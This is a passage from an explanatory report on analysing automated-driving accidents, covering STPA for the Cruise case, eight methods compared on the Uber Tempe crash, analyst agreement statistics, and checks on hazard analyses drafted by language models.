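NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports that by January 2025 Cruise had ended its business operations and none of its automated driving systems were running on public roads. The agency closed its investigation, citing the recall and the end of operations. It had analysed data including 2,759 reports and found five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. It noted that the vehicles had tried to avoid all five, but did not say whether better software could have prevented any of them.

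### What an analysis before the accident could have found

STPA does not require an analyst to predict that a Nissan would throw a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path, which no analyst could reasonably be expected to do. An analyst examining the command to accelerate could have written: "The driving software commands movement after a collision while a person is under the car." That description would also cover a cyclist who had fallen or someone the robotaxi itself had knocked down.

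Cruise's engineers had already given the car different responses to frontal and side impacts, and programmed it to treat unidentified small objects as possible people. The next step was to ask how the software could misjudge a person's position. A diagram of the lidar's coverage near the front bumper would have been a sensible place to look.

Fault injection could then have shown why the error mattered. In simulation, engineers could have changed "front" to "side" after a collision with a pedestrian and observed whether the car moved. They could also have altered the lane edge on the map. Waiting for the problem to appear on the road would have been far less effective. At Cruise's own estimated rate, its cars would have had to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once.

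The first impact was harder to anticipate. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the software could have tracked a pedestrian through such a collision. But an analyst could have identified a more ordinary hazard there, a pedestrian stranded between moving lanes. Koopman notes that the pedestrian might have seen the Nissan and run back in front of the robotaxi. A requirement to slow down near a stranded pedestrian would have helped in both situations, though engineers would have had to check that it did not cause too many rear-end collisions.

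The analysis would also have had to weigh the danger of moving against the danger of blocking the road. Cruise could have made the car wait after any collision that might involve a person, and pull over only once a remote assistant had confirmed that nobody was underneath. If the assistant could not tell from the cameras, the car would have had to wait for someone to check in person. In San Francisco, Cruise's support staff reached the scene within 10 to 15 minutes.

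## How far the results can be trusted

A second analyst could read the same two reports on the Cruise accident and list different latent conditions, or assign the same ones to different layers. If competent analysts often disagree, the repairs a company chooses will depend on which analyst it hires. Even when analysts agree on a finding, it is useful only if acting on it makes accidents less likely.

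### Eight methods applied to the Uber crash

In 2019, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compared several methods in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* by applying them all to the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. They were looking for a method that a proposed British road collision investigator could use.

| Method | What it found in Tempe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: links decisions and events at every level, from government to the road | 39 decisions, actions and events | Shows decisions but not what influenced them |
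| CAST: the accident-analysis counterpart of STPA | Control flaws at every level, including Volvo letting Uber disable its emergency braking | Takes time, and human and organisational factors are hard to place |
| EAST: maps networks of tasks, information and people | Problems in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 participants (counting objects such as the car) | Complex diagrams |
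| Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS): sorts failures into set categories | 12 failures, from phone use to poor identification of risky behaviour | Omits government and regulators |
| FRAM: studies how normal variations in performance combine | 7 of 13 functions did not work as expected | Omits government and regulators |
| Fault tree | Three main branches: where Herzberg crossed, the disabled braking and the operator's late response | Shows interactions poorly |
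| Bow-tie: sets out causes, defences and consequences around one hazardous event | Six threats and the defences that failed to stop them | Omits interactions and regulation |
| STEP: plots each participant's actions on a timeline | The sequence from the car leaving its garage to the emergency call | Omits management and regulation |

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, with an "Actor Map" of everyone who could have influenced the event. They identified 19 such actors in the Tempe case. Only AcciMap and CAST covered all six levels of the system, from equipment to government. AcciMap also met six of seven principles about how accidents develop, while most of the others met five. AcciMap led to 21 recommendations, from international standards for road tests to putting phones in the glovebox.

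These ratings are the researchers' own judgements. The seven principles come from Jens Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap, so his method unsurprisingly did well on them. On the other hand, Stanton helped to develop the version of EAST in the comparison and did not recommend it. The same team applied all eight methods, so a fact they noticed while using one could easily turn up in the others, and the results probably differ less than if eight separate teams had applied them.

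The results depended at least as much on the available facts as on the method. Stanton and colleagues worked from a short preliminary report and news articles. None of their eight analyses mentions that Uber's software discarded Herzberg's tracking history or waited a second before braking, because these details emerged later. They also wrote that the road had no lighting and recommended improving the lighting, but according to the NTSB's final report, street lights illuminated the road. Analysts should therefore record the date of their evidence and revisit their findings when a fuller report appears.

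### A second look at the same crash

Appicharla (2026) had the final report for *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, which combined the Swiss cheese model with the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, a long list of questions about whether each control and management process was "less than adequate". The study produced 14 numbered observations.

Both studies criticise the disabled emergency braking, the reliance on a single operator and the weak regulation of road tests. Only Stanton and colleagues discuss the paved central reservation, which looked like a pedestrian crossing but had small, unlit signs telling people to cross elsewhere. Appicharla, unlike them, asks why the software's labels kept changing, and points out that the NTSB did not establish whether gaps in the training data were responsible. The question matters because the answer would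 affect how engineers should repair the software.

Appicharla is less convincing when attributing decisions to mental biases, such as "omission bias" among policymakers, because we can't tell from a missing rule what they were thinking. The study also concludes that the NTSB's recommendations do not address socio-technical risks, but this is hard to reconcile with the recommendations the NTSB made to federal and state authorities.

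### Measuring agreement between analysts

Two analysts who sorted findings into the four layers at random would still agree on about a quarter of them. Statisticians allow for this with coefficients such as kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

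Suppose two analysts agree on 70 of 100 findings. If both use the four layers equally often, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 0.25 and kappa is 0.60. If both put 85 per cent of findings under design and 5 per cent under each of the other layers, Pₑ rises to 0.73 and kappa falls to −0.11, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient, has the same scale. Its usual thresholds are 0.8 for reliable results and 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

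Researchers have tested HFACS in this way many times. It builds on Reason's Swiss cheese model and has 19 categories grouped into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that precede them, supervision and organisational influences. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 people who had just completed a two-day course to classify 95 causes from real accident reports. Two weeks later, 59 of them repeated the task.

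| Comparison | Four levels | 19 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Between different people | 84.8% agreement, alpha 0.79 | 68.7% agreement, alpha 0.67 |
| Same person, two weeks apart | 90.2% agreement, alpha 0.87 | 78.5% agreement, alpha 0.77 |

Five categories fell below the threshold in both comparisons, two on errors by front-line workers and three on supervision. One statement described a forklift driver who underestimated a container's weight. This could be a bad decision or a mistake of perception, and the statement is too brief to show which. In other cases people misread the statement. For example, about 11 per cent classified a supervisor's rule-breaking as a violation by ordinary workers.

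In the journal version, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) called HFACS reliable. That is fair for the four levels but overstated for the 19 categories, where alpha was barely high enough to support tentative conclusions.

The task was also easier than a real investigation, because someone had already picked out the causes. Ergai contrasts the results with a study of military air traffic control, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, in which participants taught themselves from a workbook. Agreement on categories was only 36.1 per cent among four controllers and 34.5 per cent among three human factors specialists. Groups this small give imprecise figures, but many companies have no more than three or four analysts.

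Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* and found that most reported acceptable agreement. More training raised agreement, and departures from the original categories lowered it. Wiegmann and Shappell created the system, so they had an interest in the result, though a later *Letter to the Editor* acknowledged that some of the reported levels were not acceptable.

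Raters can also disagree about the causes that matter even when their overall agreement score is good. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips had 22 military officers classify an aviation incident and obtained an average kappa of 0.75. The officers agreed strongly about which factors had not contributed. Analysts should therefore report agreement on the factors that at least one rater selected, as well as the overall score.

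None of these studies tested Cummings's taxonomy, so their figures are only a rough guide to how it would perform. People should find it easier to agree on four broad layers than on 19 categories, but one delay in the tram case could fit both maintenance and oversight.

### A test for two analysts

A company can test its own analysts at little cost. Two people list their findings separately and compare them before discussing the case. Suppose one lists 20 findings, the other lists 25, and 15 appear on both lists. Together they have 30 different findings, so they share half. If they worked independently and every finding was equally easy to spot, the total number would be about

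20 × 25 ÷ 15 ≈ 33,

which suggests that both missed about three. The true number is probably higher, because analysts with similar training tend to miss the same things. It would help to choose a second analyst from a different background, such as a maintenance technician to work alongside a software engineer.

The company should calculate kappa separately for the layers assigned to the 15 shared findings, because two analysts can agree on every layer and still have found different problems.

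### Whether findings prevent accidents

Analysts can agree and still be wrong. Stanton and colleagues report little evidence that most of their eight methods are reliable or valid, where a valid method is one that detects the real underlying causes. Analysts have also typically used HFACS after an investigation to sort causes that others had already found, so it cannot recover evidence that the investigators never collected.

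Prevention also depends on what people do with the findings. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, but Tesla did not act on the request. Violations also continued after Waymo's school bus update.

Crash counts are often too small to show whether a remedy worked. Suppose a bus fleet has four collisions in the year before a repair and one in the year after, with the same mileage. If the repair had made no difference, each of the five collisions would have been equally likely to fall in either year. The chance of no more than one in the second year would be

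(1 + 5) ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 19 per cent.

If the relevant near misses fell from 40 to 10, the corresponding chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. Near misses are therefore a more sensitive measure, provided staff record them the same way in both years and the near misses arise from the same hazard as the collisions.

### Objections to layered models

Leveson and Thomas object that the Swiss cheese model shows a chain of failures, and the same objection applies to the four layers. In Tempe the causes affected each other. Uber's limits on braking made the operator's attention more important, while logging events on a tablet made it harder for her to watch the road. A table with one row per layer does not show this connection. Analysts can keep the table and draw arrows between its rows, as AcciMap does, with evidence for each arrow.

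The picture of aligned holes also gives little information about time. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, relay the criticism that it shows only that an accident must happen eventually, possibly long after the system has gone out of use. They also describe "practical drift", in which daily work slowly moves away from written procedures. Stanton and colleagues concede that AcciMap does not capture such a shift, and suggest adding diagrams of feedback loops. For example, months without a crash might lead managers to check fewer videos, letting operators' attention slip further unnoticed.

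Hindsight bias is a more serious problem. Appicharla warns that people who know the outcome overestimate what others could have foreseen, but still rates federal policy, federal vehicle standards and Arizona's oversight "less than adequate". An analyst can reduce this bias by writing down what each decision-maker knew at the time, before judging the decision.

It also helps to compare companies that have had an accident with similar companies that have not. Suppose 90 per cent of companies with a serious crash had no outside review of their test plans, but 80 per cent of companies without a serious crash had no review either. The missing review would barely distinguish the two groups. If the second figure were 30 per cent, the missing review would deserve much more attention. A weakness that nearly every company shares may still be dangerous, but the analyst needs other evidence to show it.

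Public cases may be unrepresentative as well. Most of the detailed evidence comes from a few crashes that killed or badly injured someone and led to long investigations. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Safety Failures in Autonomous Driving* (Rahardjo, Winnyarto and colleagues, 2026) relied on such material, including official reports and academic articles. It combined Swiss cheese layers with the SHELL model, which describes how a person at the centre interacts with software, hardware, the environment and other people. In Tempe, for instance, an analyst using SHELL would look at the late alert (software) and the loss of the second operator (other people).

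Rahardjo and colleagues found that interface problems, such as inconspicuous alerts and poor communication at handovers, repeatedly combined with weaknesses elsewhere in the system. They concluded that failures in automated driving are predominantly socio-technical. A qualitative study of selected cases can show that these combinations occur, but not that they predominate. Analysts who use a model built around people's interactions are also likely to find problems in those interactions. To estimate how common a problem is, a company needs a random sample of its own incidents, including minor ones.

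Fixed categories can hide new kinds of failure. When Stanton and colleagues applied HFACS to the Tempe crash, they put the software's misclassification of Herzberg under "technological environment", one of the preconditions for unsafe acts by people. This treated an error by the system that was driving as background to human error. AcciMap avoids this problem because it has no fixed categories, but its results depend more on the analyst and are harder to combine across accidents.

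A reasonable compromise is to describe each finding in plain words before filing it, and to keep an "other" category. If several findings in that category are similar, the company can create a new category and reclassify its old cases. It should not do this often, because changing the categories makes agreement harder to maintain.

### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

Language models are attractive for STPA, which is laborious, because they can produce a long list of hazards quickly. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that tools built on these models need a hazard analysis of their own. They list typical errors, including citing safety standards that do not exist or do not apply, writing requirements too vague to test ("the system should be safe"), and keeping no record of which prompt produced which result.

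Their own tool lets a model write the losses, hazards and control structure freely. It then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply. Automatic checks look for vague wording, unverified standards and missing links before the tool will export a finished report. These steps prevent the model from skipping an entry, but if the control structure lacks a remote assistant, the tool creates no entries for one.

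The researchers gave the models 21 rules for writing an analysis and tested them on 20 deliberately difficult prompts. The average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, but general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest did not improve it. When the researchers had the tool analyse its own design, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together arrived at 18 of the 21 rules and all eight rules in a second set, which covers matters such as record-keeping. A weaker pair of models arrived at 12 of the first set and three of the second, so newer models may well do better.

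These scores mainly measure how well the output follows the rules, not how many real hazards a tool would miss in a vehicle. The rule check searches for particular wording, and it agreed only modestly with a language model acting as judge (kappa of 0.39). When the researchers repeated the test under fixed settings, they did not reproduce an earlier result that seemed to show full coverage.

Comparing the models' lists was also difficult. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement when two models had only used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words helped, but matching by meaning raised measured agreement by a further 43 to 61 percentage points. Human analysts face the same problem if one writes "late braking" and another writes "failed to slow in time", so someone needs to read both lists before counting the overlap.

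Reviewing the output can take longer than producing it. The tool generated 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system, and at five minutes each, the longest list would take a reviewer about 15 hours. A reviewer who reads the draft first may also accept its description of the system too readily, so it is better to sketch the control structure and main hazards beforehand. Checking the output with a second model is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because models trained on similar text may miss the same things.

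A company can test a drafting tool on a near miss from its own records, giving it the system description from before the incident. A famous accident would be a poor test, because accounts of it may be in the model's training data.

### A checklist for a finished analysis

- Does the analysis give the date and source of its evidence, and has anyone updated it since the final investigation report?
- Did at least two people list findings separately, and does the analysis record where they disagreed?
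- Does each finding have a confidence grade and name the evidence that could change it?
- Does the analysis show how weaknesses in different layers affected each other?
- Did the analyst judge past decisions by what people knew at the time, and look for the same weaknesses where no accident had happened?
- Is there a place for findings that fit none of the categories?
- If a language model drafted any part, did a person check the control structure against the real system and look up every standard it cited?
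- Does each remedy have an owner, a deadline and a measure that would show if it was not working?
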